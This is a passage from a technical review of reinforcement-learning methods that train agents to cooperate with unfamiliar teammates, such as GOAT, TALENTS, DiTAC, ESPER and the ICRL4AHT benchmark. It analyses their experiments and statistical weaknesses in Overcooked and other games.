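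It measures the shortfall as *regret*, the return a teammate earns with a copy of itself minus the return it earns with the ego agent. For example, an idle cook's team might serve no soup with the cook's copy and one with the ego agent, while an anticlockwise cook's team might serve six with its copy and two with the ego agent. A search for high regret chooses the anticlockwise cook, because the ego agent's team could be serving four more soups. A search for the lowest team score would choose the idle cook, who offers little to learn from. ROTATE, another ad hoc teamwork method, also uses regret to generate teammates.

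The search network might still learn to create saboteurs if it could change how teammates behave. Chaudhary and colleagues prevent this by freezing the generative model, so the network can only choose among teammates the model can already produce. In their tests, the search moved to a new region of the latent space after a while, presumably because the ego agent had learned to handle teammates from the old one.

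Using a teammate's return with a copy of itself as the standard can understate the regret for specialists. Two cooks who only handle onions would serve nothing together, so an onion specialist would appear to offer no room for improvement, although a partner who handles the plates could make the team productive. The return with a best response would be a better standard, but it takes much more computation.

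Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents. In Multi-Strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that of GAMMA or the agent trained directly with MEP, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score. The version of GAMMA in this study used no human games, so the results do not show whether searching for weaknesses works better than steering towards human play.

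GOAT makes the agent less dependent on correctly guessing the future mix of teammates, which helps when the mix shifts among teammates that the generative model can produce. It does not restore missing styles. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that GOAT depends heavily on a well-trained generative model and enough data.

### Updating the guess during play

The ego agent must also recognise its teammate's style. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, which groups the points in a latent space into clusters and treats each cluster as a teammate type. It sets the number of clusters using an automatic measure of how cleanly the points separate, which gave 11 clusters in one kitchen. The ego agent then trains with teammates from each cluster and learns a different tendency for each.

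During a game, the agent keeps a weight for every cluster, starting with equal weights. After each action $a$ by the teammate, it updates them in two steps:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(a \mid z_c)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $z_c$ is a point from cluster $c$, $p(a \mid z_c)$ is the probability of the action under that cluster, and $K$ is the number of clusters. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this would be the ordinary Bayesian update. Li and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.2, so that each action has less effect on the weights, and $\alpha$ to 0.4, so that 40% of the total weight is always shared equally among the clusters. With 11 clusters, no cluster's weight can fall below about 4% or rise above about 64%.

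The sharing step fixes a weakness of Bayesian type inference, which can permanently rule out a type that the teammate later adopts. Li and colleagues tested it by swapping in a different teammate halfway through a game. The agent changed its guess, while a version without the sharing step did not and scored lower in the second half. Equal starting weights also keep a style that is common in the record from delaying recognition of a rare one, provided the rare style has its own cluster.

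In their human study, 119 people played four-minute games with TALENTS, GAMMA and an agent trained directly with the population. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both. The training data came from simulated teammates with assigned preferences, much like those of Yu and colleagues, and included no human games.

The method reduces the harm from a change in the mix of teammates, but Li and colleagues say it can truly generalise only to teammates who behave like those in the training data. They also cite a mathematical guarantee that, when a teammate uses a new strategy, the agent will do no worse than the response to the closest known strategy would. This claim seems too strong because the guarantee concerns errors in predicting the teammate's actions, not the team's score, and a cluster can predict a new teammate's actions well even if the response paired with it is poor.

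Their agent did badly in Forced Coordination, partly because its training gave priority to teammates with whom it scored poorly. In that kitchen, these were often unskilled teammates who made it hard to score at all, so the agent spent more and more of its training with partners from whom it could learn little. GOAT's use of regret is meant to avoid this problem.

### More teammates, same missing soup

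An agent can meet a wide range of teammates and still fail to learn to work well with them. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that this happens when a team must complete a long chain of actions before receiving any reward. In a three-agent kitchen where cooks had to pass ingredients along a line, a standard learning method scored 68% lower than a simple hand-written passing strategy.

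Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), adds three rewards to the official score. While building a small pool of training teams, it rewards an action that makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next four steps. Putting an onion where a partner can reach it might earn this reward long before any soup is ready. At the same stage, IBTS rewards actions that are unusual among the pool's teams, so that the teams develop different habits. While training the final ego agent, it rewards changes that make the current game look more like those of successful teams in the pool. It calculates

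$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m)$$

where, in this formula, $m$ is a whole team in the pool, $p(m)$ is how strongly the recent play resembles that team, and $S(m)$ is the team's past performance on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the play looks 60% like a team rated 0.9 and 40% like one rated 0.4, which makes $Q$ 0.70. If the split is 80:20 ten steps later, $Q$ has risen to 0.80 and the agent earns a small bonus.

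Thirty people tested IBTS against GAMMA and MEP in three kitchens. Ten each played with an agent as a team of two, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with an agent as a team of three. IBTS scored significantly higher than both other methods in the two-player passing kitchen and in three-player Forced Coordination, but had no significant advantage in the other four combinations of kitchen and team size. With only ten teams per condition, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

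The results support a modest version of the argument, which is that extra guidance helps more than variety alone in some kitchens. IBTS addresses the difficulty of learning a good response even when suitable teammates are available. It does not directly repair any of the three data faults. Sheng and Paleja note that it also depends on its pool, since the agent can't be steered towards a form of cooperation that no team in the pool has learned.

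### Pairing by design

None of these six studies tests for type confounding, as Xing and colleagues did with their predator-prey game.

The ego agents are less exposed to confounding than Alice was, because they learn from new games instead of a finished log. When the training program draws each teammate without regard to the ego agent's current policy, the draw works like Alice's coin toss. GOAT and priority sampling drop this independence by design, so a later version of the agent can score lower because its teammates have become harder. This causes little trouble during training, since all six studies use versions of PPO, which learns from a recent batch of games and then discards it. The problem would be worse if someone kept all the games in a replay buffer and trained another agent on them.

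Practice could have confounded the tests with people. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose as participants played more rounds, and about half of the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked. Randomising the order of the agents prevented the GAMMA agents from looking better than they were, as they would have if everyone had played with them last.

The human records could still cause confounding. A recorded cook may have waited by the pot because a reliable partner was bringing the onions. A clone that takes only the current situation as input could learn to wait there with any partner, including an ego agent that never brings onions. Carroll and colleagues removed low-scoring pairs, which would make this more likely because the remaining cooks had more reason to trust their partners.

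## Sequence models trained on recorded team play

A clone copies the bad games in its record along with the good ones. Developers can get better play from the same record by also training on the scores, so that the model copies the moves that came before high scores. The *Decision Transformer*, introduced in 2021, does this with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. TAGET and DiTAC, two systems from 2025, adapt the idea to ad hoc teamwork. But a high score may be due more to a player's partner than to the player's own moves, in which case it is a poor guide to which moves to copy.

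### Setting a target score

The Decision Transformer treats a recorded game as a sequence that lists, for each time step, the situation, the action, and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards recorded from that step to the end of the game. In the kitchen, a team that delivers five soups starts with a return-to-go of 100 points, which falls to 80 after the first delivery. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the recent history and the return-to-go.

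During a new game nobody knows the future rewards, so the developer supplies a target $R^*$ instead. The agent takes the action that the network predicts and subtracts each reward $r_t$ as it arrives:

$$\hat R_1 = R^*, \qquad \hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

Given a target of 100 points, the agent does what cooks usually did in the same situation when their team went on to earn 100 more.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) attributes the popularity of such methods to their simplicity and strong results on standard offline tests. But most of those tests use simulated robots or Atari games, which involve little or no randomness. In a game without randomness, repeating a sequence of actions earns the same score.

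### When the high score was luck

Randomness breaks that guarantee. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model with target $R$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s, R) \propto p(a \mid s)\; p(R \mid s, a)$$

The formula multiplies how often the record contains the action by how often the action led to a return of $R$. It leaves out cases where the action led to a different return, however bad.

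Paster and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game that offers three choices. The first always pays 1. The second is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average over all outcomes. The third is a worse gamble that never pays exactly 1. The games were recorded from random play, so each choice appears equally often. Among the recorded games that paid 1, two-thirds used the sure option and one-third used the first gamble. A model with a target of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3 = −0.17 on average, although the sure option would earn it 1 every time. As in Alice's shop, adding more records of the same kind would not fix this.

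### A strong partner as a lucky draw

Paster and colleagues write about random environments, not teammates, but their argument should apply to teammates too. As long as the ego agent cannot tell who its partner is, the partner's skill affects the return in the same way as randomness in the environment.

In an example game, a safe action always earns 5, while a risky one earns 10 with a strong teammate and nothing with a weak one. If 20% of teammates are strong, the risky action earns 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. But a model given a target return of 10 will always choose it, because the safe action never earned 10 in any recorded game. A target of 5 would lead the model to play safe, but a developer who sees returns of 10 in the log has no obvious reason to set the target that low.

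Every recorded game that earned 10 had a strong teammate, so a model given a target of 10 acts as if its partner were certainly strong. Watching the partner first may not correct this. If the risk also paid off with weak teammates, say in 5% of games, the model would still take it with a partner who was almost certainly weak, because nothing else ever earned 10. If the risk never paid off with weak teammates, the log has no game that matches both the partner and the target, so the network has to extrapolate. A failed attempt doesn't lower the target either, because the return-to-go falls only when a reward arrives.

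This error differs from confounding, and CTCAT's weights would not correct it. They give every policy the same mix of teammates, but the model would take the risky action whether 20% or 2% of those teammates were strong. Reweighting changes how often games with a return of 10 appear to occur, but all of those games still include the risky action.

When several actions can reach the target, the model also favours those that appear most often in the log. Suppose Alice had used policy 1 in two-thirds of her cats' stays and policy 2 in the rest, and weighting had already corrected the policies' success rates to 50% and 60%. Policy 1 would still account for 62.5% of the pleased customers, so a model with "pleased customer" as its target would choose the worse policy more often than the better one.

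### Labelling games by what the agent controlled

Paster and colleagues' remedy, called ESPER, replaces each game's return with the average return of games in which the agent played similarly. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the recorded games into clusters. Its training rewards clusters that help to predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help a second network to predict how the environment will respond.
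2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The policy trains as in the Decision Transformer, but with these averages in place of the actual returns.

The penalty in the first phase comes from a theorem. Let $z$ be any label attached to a game, such as its return or its cluster. With unlimited data, a policy trained this way can reliably achieve $z$ if and only if

$$p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = p(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z)$$

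Given everything that has happened so far, the label must not help predict the next situation $s_t$. The label "earned 10" fails this condition because it shows that the risk will succeed. The label "took the risk" passes because it only repeats what the agent did. If ESPER sorted the games by action, it would label the safe ones 5 and the risky ones 2. Choosing the highest label, 5, as the target would then lead to the safe action.

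Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average return of each action and gives deliberately low estimates for actions outside the data. They used the gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of failing to play in the rightmost column, and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. The highest possible average score in each game is 1.

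| | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results for any target, averaged over three training runs. The Decision Transformer's Connect Four figure is uncertain, because Paster and colleagues write that it never averaged more than 0.2. If that is correct, the Decision Transformer has no lead over CQL, but ESPER is ahead of both either way. As the theory predicts, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of 5 million frames did not improve the Decision Transformer in the game 2048.

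CQL's perfect score in the gambling game shows that the flaw is in conditioning on returns, not in offline learning itself. A method that averages over good and bad outcomes would also value the risky action at 2 and the safe one at 5.

Connect Four is the closest of the three tests to teamwork, because luck in it comes from another player's mistakes. Some of the recorded games come from a policy that always plays in the rightmost column, which presumably wins when the opponent fails to block it. But the opponent follows the same rule in every game, so the agent has no player types to recognise, and there is no link between its policy and the player it meets.

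If there were such a link, ESPER could make the same mistake as Alice. Its theory assumes that the next situation depends only on the present one and the agent's action, which is untrue when a hidden teammate also affects what happens next. Sorting Alice's cats by policy would pass the label test, since the label only repeats which policy she used. The cluster averages would be her raw success rates, which are higher for the wrong policy. ESPER would need something like CTCAT's weights when it calculates the averages.

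It also needs a reasonably good model of how the environment, which in ad hoc teamwork would include the teammates, responds. Paster and colleagues warn that the clustering may fail without such a model, and that the clustering results can vary with the training settings.

### TAGET and a target that follows the teammate

Zhang and colleagues designed TAGET to learn teamwork entirely from recorded games. It keeps the Decision Transformer's sequence modelling but predicts the return-to-go from the teammates' behaviour and updates the prediction during play. It also predicts sub-goals for the team, which in a kitchen might include a pot containing three onions. When a teammate changes its behaviour, the predictions change too, so the ego agent can adapt.

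A predicted return-to-go could reduce the problem of luck. With a partner who looks weak, a realistic prediction in the safe-or-risky game would be much closer to 5 than to 10, so the agent would be more likely to play safe. But the prediction comes from the same log. If an earlier agent took the risk mostly with partners it had found to be strong, 80% of the risky games might have strong teammates, giving an average return of 8. With a new partner whose skill was still unclear, the risk would then look better than the safe action, even though its average return is only 2 when 20% of partners are strong.

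*PADiff*, which shares three authors with the TAGET paper, compares TAGET with several other methods. In each game, its experiments used three populations of teammates to collect the training data and a fourth for testing. The test population had 12 policies, split into a group of four and a group of eight. The table gives the average return with each group, in the order 4 / 8.

| | Predator-prey | Food-gathering | Overcooked |
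|---|---|---|---|
| LIAM | 55.7 / 53.8 | 0.000 / 0.065 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| ODITS | 53.6 / 53.1 | 0.080 / 0.000 | 0.18 / 0.06 |
| CQL | 60.0 / 59.5 | 0.020 / 0.000 | 0.64 / 0.46 |
| TAGET | 61.2 / 60.1 | 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.54 / 0.63 |
| PADiff | 67.0 / 65.7 | 0.130 / 0.117 | 0.88 / 0.71 |

TAGET matched or beat LIAM and ODITS in all six comparisons. Its advantage was less consistent over CQL, a general offline method with no component for modelling teammates. The two were about a point apart in predator-prey, which is within the margin of error, and CQL had the higher average with the smaller group in Overcooked.

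CQL also beat LIAM and ODITS in both predator-prey and both Overcooked comparisons, even though LIAM and ODITS are designed to model teammates. This is probably because they were designed to learn by playing. When an agent that learns this way overrates an unfamiliar action, it normally tries the action, gets a poor result and corrects its estimate. An agent that learns only from a fixed record never gets that correction, and CQL is meant to compensate by giving unfamiliar actions pessimistic estimates. The weak scores of LIAM and ODITS on recorded data are therefore poor evidence against modelling teammates.

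In the *PADiff* experiments, the ego agent can see the whole game, so the results may understate the value of TAGET, which is also meant for agents that see only part of it.

PADiff, the highest scorer throughout, is a *diffusion model*, which starts with a random action and refines it in steps until it resembles the recorded ones. It also learns during training to predict the team's future reward and a future state of the game, and removing either prediction substantially lowered its scores. It does not use a target return, which rules out errors from targeting a score that depended on luck. But it is trained mainly to reproduce the recorded actions, so it can still learn behavior that was common in the log but bad for a new partner.

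### DiTAC's short list of behaviours

DiTAC, by Wang and colleagues, keeps the return-to-go and adds a summary of the team. The summary comes from a *codebook*, a learned list of 64 vectors that each stand for one kind of agent behaviour. Training on a stretch of recorded play works as follows:

1. Split the stretch into two parts. The first contains the observations and actions of every agent on the team, and the second contains only the ego agent's next ten steps.
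2. In the first part, replace the data of some randomly chosen agents with zeros. This is called *masking*.
3. Pass the masked data through a transformer encoder, which produces a vector $z_i$ for each agent $i$.
4. Replace each vector with the nearest one in the codebook.
5. Train a decoder to reconstruct the first part from these codes, including the masked agents' data.
6. Average the codes into one team summary, and train a second transformer to predict the ego agent's actions from this summary and its own ten steps.

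The fourth step is a simple search for the closest match:

$$E_i = e_j, \quad \text{where } j = \arg\min_j \lVert z_i - e_j \rVert_2$$

Training also moves the vectors and their codes closer together, so that less information is lost in the replacement.

Masking prepares the agent for real play, where it sees only its own part of the game. During play, DiTAC masks all the teammates' data and infers the team summary from the ego agent's observations and actions. For example, if two recorded predators usually closed in on a prey from opposite sides, the ego agent's position may be a clue to where its partner is.

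The codebook is meant to help with unseen teammates. An unfamiliar teammate could produce a vector unlike any in training, and the second transformer might respond to it erratically, so DiTAC replaces the vector with the nearest code, which is a familiar input. As with the fixed list in *RecBayes*, the drawback is that DiTAC assigns a code even to a teammate that resembles none of the codes.

A skewed record could also affect what the codes represent. Training minimises average error over the recorded games, so a rare style adds little to that average and could share a code with a common one. With only 12 training policies, 64 codes were probably enough to represent every style. Changing the codebook size to 32, 128 or 256 made little difference to the scores.

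By default, the first part of the stretch is one time step long. Wang and colleagues also tried two, three and five steps but found no consistent gain, and they suggest that longer stretches of mediocre play add noise. One step seems unlikely to identify a teammate's lasting habits, especially when it comes from before the ego agent's last ten steps. The summary may describe the team's situation at that moment more than the kind of teammate.

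### Testing DiTAC with strangers

Wang and colleagues built separate training and test populations of 12 policies each. For each population, they trained four policies and saved each one at three points in training.

The experiments use three kinds of game. In food-gathering, two agents with a 5×5 view search a 20×20 grid for four items and must work together to collect each one. In predator-prey, teams of two, three, four or eight chase 4 to 12 randomly moving prey on a 10×10 grid. The third game is a battle from the video game StarCraft, in which eight units, four of them controlled by DiTAC, must agree on which of two guarded points to attack.

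They compared DiTAC with five other methods:

- an ordinary Decision Transformer;
- Prompt-DT, a Decision Transformer that also receives the recent team history, but without masking or a codebook;
- DiTAC-BC, a version of DiTAC with all the returns removed;
- offline versions of LIAM and ODITS.

DiTAC and DiTAC-BC performed best overall. Prompt-DT nearly matched DiTAC in food-gathering, but did worse than the ordinary Decision Transformer in predator-prey and StarCraft, and fell further behind as teams grew. Adding the team history is therefore not enough to explain DiTAC's lead. The masking and codebook seem to help, although Wang and colleagues do not test them separately. Offline LIAM and ODITS were weak and erratic, though ODITS showed some learning in predator-prey and LIAM a little in StarCraft.

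DiTAC-BC, which copies the recorded games without using their returns, performed about as well as the full system in most games and better in predator-prey with eight agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that the eight-agent recordings, whose average return was 75% of the highest, were good enough for copying to work. But the average was only 37% to 46% of the highest in the two smallest predator-prey games, so good data cannot be the whole reason that using returns helped so little.

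Alternatively, the returns may have mostly reflected the partner. Policies saved at different points in training probably differ in skill, much like the strong and weak teammates in the safe-or-risky game. A high return-to-go would then often mean a better-trained partner, and would be little help in choosing the ego agent's actions. The published results neither confirm nor rule this out. Wang and colleagues could have tested it by running DiTAC with several targets and comparing each target with the score it produced, as Paster and colleagues did.

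*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* also found that using returns in training made little difference. A sequence model trained offline to maximise return did about as well with unseen teammates as Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which only predict actions.

### Falling short of the record

DiTAC's lead over the other methods does not show how well it plays with strangers. Its scores can be set beside the average and highest returns in the games it learned from:

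| | Average in the record | Highest in the record | DiTAC with unseen teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-gathering, 2 agents | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.244 |
| Predator-prey, 2 agents | 18.5 | 40 | 7.8 |
| Predator-prey, 3 agents | 22.2 | 60 | 30.0 |
| Predator-prey, 4 agents | 51.2 | 80 | 46.3 |
| Predator-prey, 8 agents | 89.4 | 120 | 89.1 |
| StarCraft, 8 agents | 3.26 | 9.07 | 2.21 |

If a return of 0.5 in food-gathering means the pair collected all four items, and every item counts equally, the recorded pairs collected three on average, while DiTAC and an unseen teammate collected about two. Judging by the highest returns in predator-prey, each prey is probably worth 10 points. If so, the recorded pairs caught nearly two of the four prey on average, while DiTAC and its partner caught less than one.

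These gaps do not measure how much DiTAC lost by playing with unseen teammates, because the test teammates may have been better or worse players than those in the recorded games. A fairer standard would be the return of a best response to each test teammate, as in *JaxAHT*, or at least the return the test teammates earn with their own population. The recorded players may also have benefited from training together. Wang and colleagues write that "joint behavior policies" produced the recorded games, which suggests that whole teams were trained and recorded as units. In *PADiff*, which generated its teammates by the same method, agents cooperated much better within their own population than across populations.

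Team size also complicates the comparison. In the eight-agent predator-prey game, DiTAC nearly equalled the record, but it was only one of eight predators. The other seven might have caught almost as many prey with a much worse partner. The two-agent games are a harder test because the ego agent is half of the team, and DiTAC fell well short of the record in both. A control in which the ego agent moved at random would show how much of each score came from the teammates.

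### A mix that nobody varied

No published result appears to show how well either system performs when some teammate types are over-represented in the training data. The *PADiff* comparison, which includes TAGET, varied the number of test policies but not the proportions of teammates in the training data. Wang and colleagues varied the codebook size, the length of the team history and the number of agents, but they did not vary the proportions of the 12 training policies or give some recorded games more weight than others. They acknowledge that the quality and diversity of the recorded data significantly affect performance and leave that question to future research.

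DiTAC's codes could be used to reweight a log without teammate labels. A developer could treat each code as a rough teammate label and count how often each way of playing appeared alongside it. But a code describes what a teammate was doing at one moment, perhaps in response to the ego agent, so weighting by codes could go wrong in the same way as weighting by how calm Alice's cats became.

If the recorded teams consisted only of agents that trained together, reweighting could not help, because each way of playing would appear only with its own partners. The developers would have to record new games in which members of different teams play together.

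## A benchmark that trains on one family of teammates and tests on another

DiTAC's test partners were new, but they had learned to play by the same method as the partners in its records. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* introduced ICRL4AHT, a benchmark that removes this similarity. Its recorded games contain only teammates produced by reinforcement learning, while its test teammates all follow hand-written rules. The data therefore leave out four whole families of teammates, which is an extreme lack of coverage. The benchmark was built to test whether an agent could make up for this through *in-context adaptation*, which means using the interaction history to change its behaviour during play, without changing the model's weights.

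### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

ICRL4AHT uses OvercookedV2, which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) designed after finding a weakness in the original game. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents trained with copies of themselves averaged 163 points with those copies but only 59 with each other. Gessler and colleagues then trained new agents that began their practice games from situations that had come up when different agents played together. These agents still practised only with copies of themselves, but their average score with other agents rose to 140. Most of the original failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible plans.

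In OvercookedV2, each cook sees only the nearby squares, and the game picks a recipe that often only one cook can see. In ICRL4AHT, a wrong soup loses 20 points, as many as a correct one earns. Some kitchens have a button that reveals the recipe for a few steps but deducts 5 points. In others, a cook has to work out the recipe from its partner's choice of ingredients or from whether the last delivery succeeded.

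### Eighty trained teammates and four scripted families

The ICRL4AHT developers used four methods to generate the training teammates for each kitchen. Two, FCP and CoMeDi, also supplied teammates for the GAMMA experiments. BRDiv trains each teammate to do well with its own partner and badly with the other teammates' partners, so that each teammate needs a different response. LBRDiv has the same aim but requires a minimum gap between the two scores. The developers discarded candidates with an average return of 20 or less, then drew 20 teammates from each method's remaining pool, for a total of 80.

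The four test families, ordered by how much they can do alone, are:

- *recipe-aware* cooks, who look up the recipe and try to follow it but get little done without help;
- *territory* cooks, who keep to one part of the kitchen, with some variants that block passages, hoard items or barely move;
- *assembly-line* cooks, who carry ingredients, handle plates and deliveries, or switch between the two jobs;
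- *utility-greedy* cooks, who rate eight possible next goals by value and distance and pursue the best one.

Discarding weak candidates made the training teammates less like the test teammates. The ego agent learned only from games with fairly competent partners, but two of the four test families almost never deliver a soup without help.

The developers also compared what different teammates would do in the same situations. Trained and scripted teammates typically chose different actions more than half the time, so the test teammates do behave differently. The same partner might still work well with both kinds, however, and this comparison doesn't test that.

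### Learning to adapt from records

The benchmark tests two methods that had worked well for single agents. *Algorithm Distillation* (AD), from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, learns from records of other agents' improvement:

1. Train an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on one task, and save its whole history from its first clumsy attempts to skilled play.
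2. Repeat this for many tasks.
3. Train a transformer to predict each recorded action from the history before it, which must span several episodes.

The third step maximises

$$\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_t$ is the history up to that point and $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, an accurate prediction of its next action is often slightly better play than the history contains. In a new task, the transformer's own attempts become the history, and its play can improve from one episode to the next.

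Laskin and colleagues trained and tested AD on ten-armed slot machines with opposite skews. The rewards were mostly under odd-numbered arms in 95% of training cases and mostly under even-numbered arms in 95% of test cases. AD still did nearly as well as the algorithm whose histories it had learned from, so it had apparently learned how to search for a good arm and not just which arms to prefer. A version trained only on expert play did poorly.

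The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer* (DPT), from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, learns from expert actions. Each training example combines a situation $s$, a set $D$ of past interactions from the same task, and the best action $a^*$ in that situation. The transformer learns to maximise

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s, D)$$

Lee and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this amounts to *posterior sampling*, which means choosing each action with the probability that it is best given the evidence so far. If the history made it 70% likely that the partner was an onion cook, DPT would handle the plates 70% of the time. Its prior comes from the training data, so it has the same weakness as any Bayesian agent whose list of partner types omits the true one.

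In ICRL4AHT, each combination of a kitchen and a teammate is one task. The developers trained an ego agent from scratch with each training teammate and recorded its progress for AD. For DPT, they labelled the recorded situations with the actions the fully trained agent would take.

### Barely better than random

Each test teammate played 100 games with each agent. With new teammates in familiar kitchens, AD averaged 8.1 points, while DPT and an agent that acted at random both averaged 7.4. These averages come from the paper's tables, which are consistent with one another. The paper's text gives different averages, including 12.4 for DPT.

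The table below averages the four kitchens that produced very similar results and lists the other two, Test Wide and Demo Wide, separately. Each cell gives the scores of AD, DPT and the random agent, in that order.

| Teammate family | Other four kitchens | Test Wide | Demo Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe-aware | 0.0 / 0.0 / −1.5 | −18.0 / −23.4 / 0.0 | −3.2 / 1.0 / 0.0 |
| Territory | 0.0 / 0.0 / −1.6 | −3.6 / −11.1 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 9.4 / 0.0 |
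| Assembly-line | 11.0 / 11.0 / 9.0 | −3.5 / −19.8 / 0.0 | 10.9 / 14.8 / 0.0 |
| Utility-greedy | 40.0 / 40.0 / 38.2 | −6.3 / −9.3 / 0.0 | 10.8 / 11.5 / 0.8 |

In familiar kitchens, AD scored below the random agent in 5 of the 24 pairings of kitchen and family, and DPT did so in 4. For these kitchens, the paper's abstract overstates the problem when it says that the two methods frequently scored below the random agent.

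The developers also tested the methods with new teammates in two kitchens that differed from those in training. The random agent had the highest average there, with 8.0 points against 6.9 for DPT and 2.6 for AD.

### Two soups that the teammate made

The scores of 40 with utility-greedy cooks are almost no evidence that the ego agent can cooperate, because the random agent scored between 35 and 40 with the same type of cook in the same four kitchens. These cooks evidently deliver two soups per game with no useful help, so the score measures their ability.

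The small lead over the random agent may not reflect cooperation either. In one kitchen with a recipe button, the random agent scored about 5 points less than AD and DPT with every teammate family, whether the teammate delivered two soups or none. Each button press deducts 5 points, so the random agent probably pressed the button about once a game, while AD and DPT had learned not to press it.

An ego agent that stood still might therefore have matched AD and DPT in all four kitchens. The developers did not include this control, which would be easy to run and would make the averages easier to interpret, because a large part of every agent's average comes from the utility-greedy family.

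The best evidence that DPT helps its teammates comes from Demo Wide, where teams with the random agent scored almost nothing and teams with DPT earned up to 14.8 points per game, about three-quarters of the value of one soup.

### Worse than doing nothing

In Test Wide, AD scored −18.0 and DPT scored −23.4 with recipe-aware cooks. On average, DPT's teams must have delivered at least one more wrong soup than correct soups per game, while the random agent's teams averaged zero.

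The game's rules penalize a cook who always makes the same soup. The recipe changes only after a correct delivery, so this cook will repeat any mistake until the game ends. With two equally likely recipes, that cook would average 0 points from one delivery, −10 from two and −25 from three. The developers do not report which deliveries failed, so this is only a possible explanation, but it fits the size of the losses.

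Test Wide is also hard for agents that learn by playing. When Gessler and colleagues paired independently trained agents there, ordinary self-play averaged −30, two of the three alternatives also averaged below zero, and the third, FCP, averaged 23. The losses in ICRL4AHT are therefore not good evidence of a weakness specific to learning from logged data.

In one of the new kitchens, which is very small, the ego agents seem to have got in their partners' way. Utility-greedy cooks earned 17.9 points there with the random agent, but only 3.3 with AD and 2.3 with DPT.

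### No improvement over many games

An agent that starts badly and then learns could still have a low average score. The developers therefore compared each agent's scores in its first 20 games with those in its last 20, and found little difference on average. Plots of the scores over time were nearly flat.

The flat curves are most informative for the less capable families of teammates. An agent may have little room to improve when its team delivers two soups in every game, but if the team delivers nothing for 100 games, the agent has failed to find a way to help, if one exists.

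The developers tried several changes. The table shows their effect in Test Wide, averaged over all four families. The random agent scored zero there.

| | AD | DPT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, with a history of 500 steps | −7.9 | −15.9 |
| History of 2,000 steps | −8.8 | −8.7 |
| Teammate's actions included in the history | −3.6 | −11.8 |
| Recurrent memory instead of a transformer | −6.5 | not tested |

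Extending the history from 2,000 steps, or about 20 games, to 10,000 steps brought only modest gains. Showing the agents their teammate's actions reduced AD's loss with recipe-aware cooks from 18.0 points to 2.2, but did not make scores rise from game to game. In the unfamiliar kitchens, the same change lowered AD's average from 2.6 to −0.5.

A model with three times as many layers, wider layers and five times as much training did only slightly better. AMAGO, the model trained to maximise return, also averaged only 8.3 points with new teammates in familiar kitchens.

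Another test used new teammates that had learned by reinforcement learning, like those in the records. AD and DPT scored moderately better with them but still barely improved during play. Testing with teammate families missing from the records therefore explains only part of the agents' poor performance.

### Did the filter change the teammate mix?

For each kitchen, the developers recorded 1,196,032,000 time steps and kept 149,504,000 for training. They chose which records to keep based on how successful the learning was, which could have removed teammates who were hard to learn with.

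Each ego agent practised in 1,024 copies of its kitchen at once, and every copy produced a record of 14,600 steps. The filter gave each record a score of

$$\bar R_{\text{end}} + (\bar R_{\text{end}} - \bar R_{\text{start}})$$

where $\bar R_{\text{start}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{end}}$ are the average returns over roughly the first and last tenth of the games. It then kept the 128 highest-scoring records for each teammate. The totals confirm this:

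$$80 \times 1{,}024 \times 14{,}600 = 1{,}196{,}032{,}000$$

$$80 \times 128 \times 14{,}600 = 149{,}504{,}000$$

Each teammate supplied 1/80 of the data both before and after filtering, so the filter did not change the mix of teammates. If the developers had kept the best 10,240 records regardless of teammate, the harder teammates could have lost most of their share.

The filter may also have distorted the data by selecting for luck. The 1,024 copies shared one ego agent and one teammate, so their records differed mainly by chance, through recipes, starting positions and exploratory moves. A record could score well because its early games were unlucky and its late games lucky. Some of the increase in the steepness of the learning curves after filtering is therefore probably luck, which a model cannot learn to reproduce, though the developers cite the steeper curves as a sign of better data.

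### Too few teammates to learn from?

The developers conclude that current sequence models struggle to infer what kind of partner they have. But their experiments don't rule out the simpler explanation that 80 teammates are too few.

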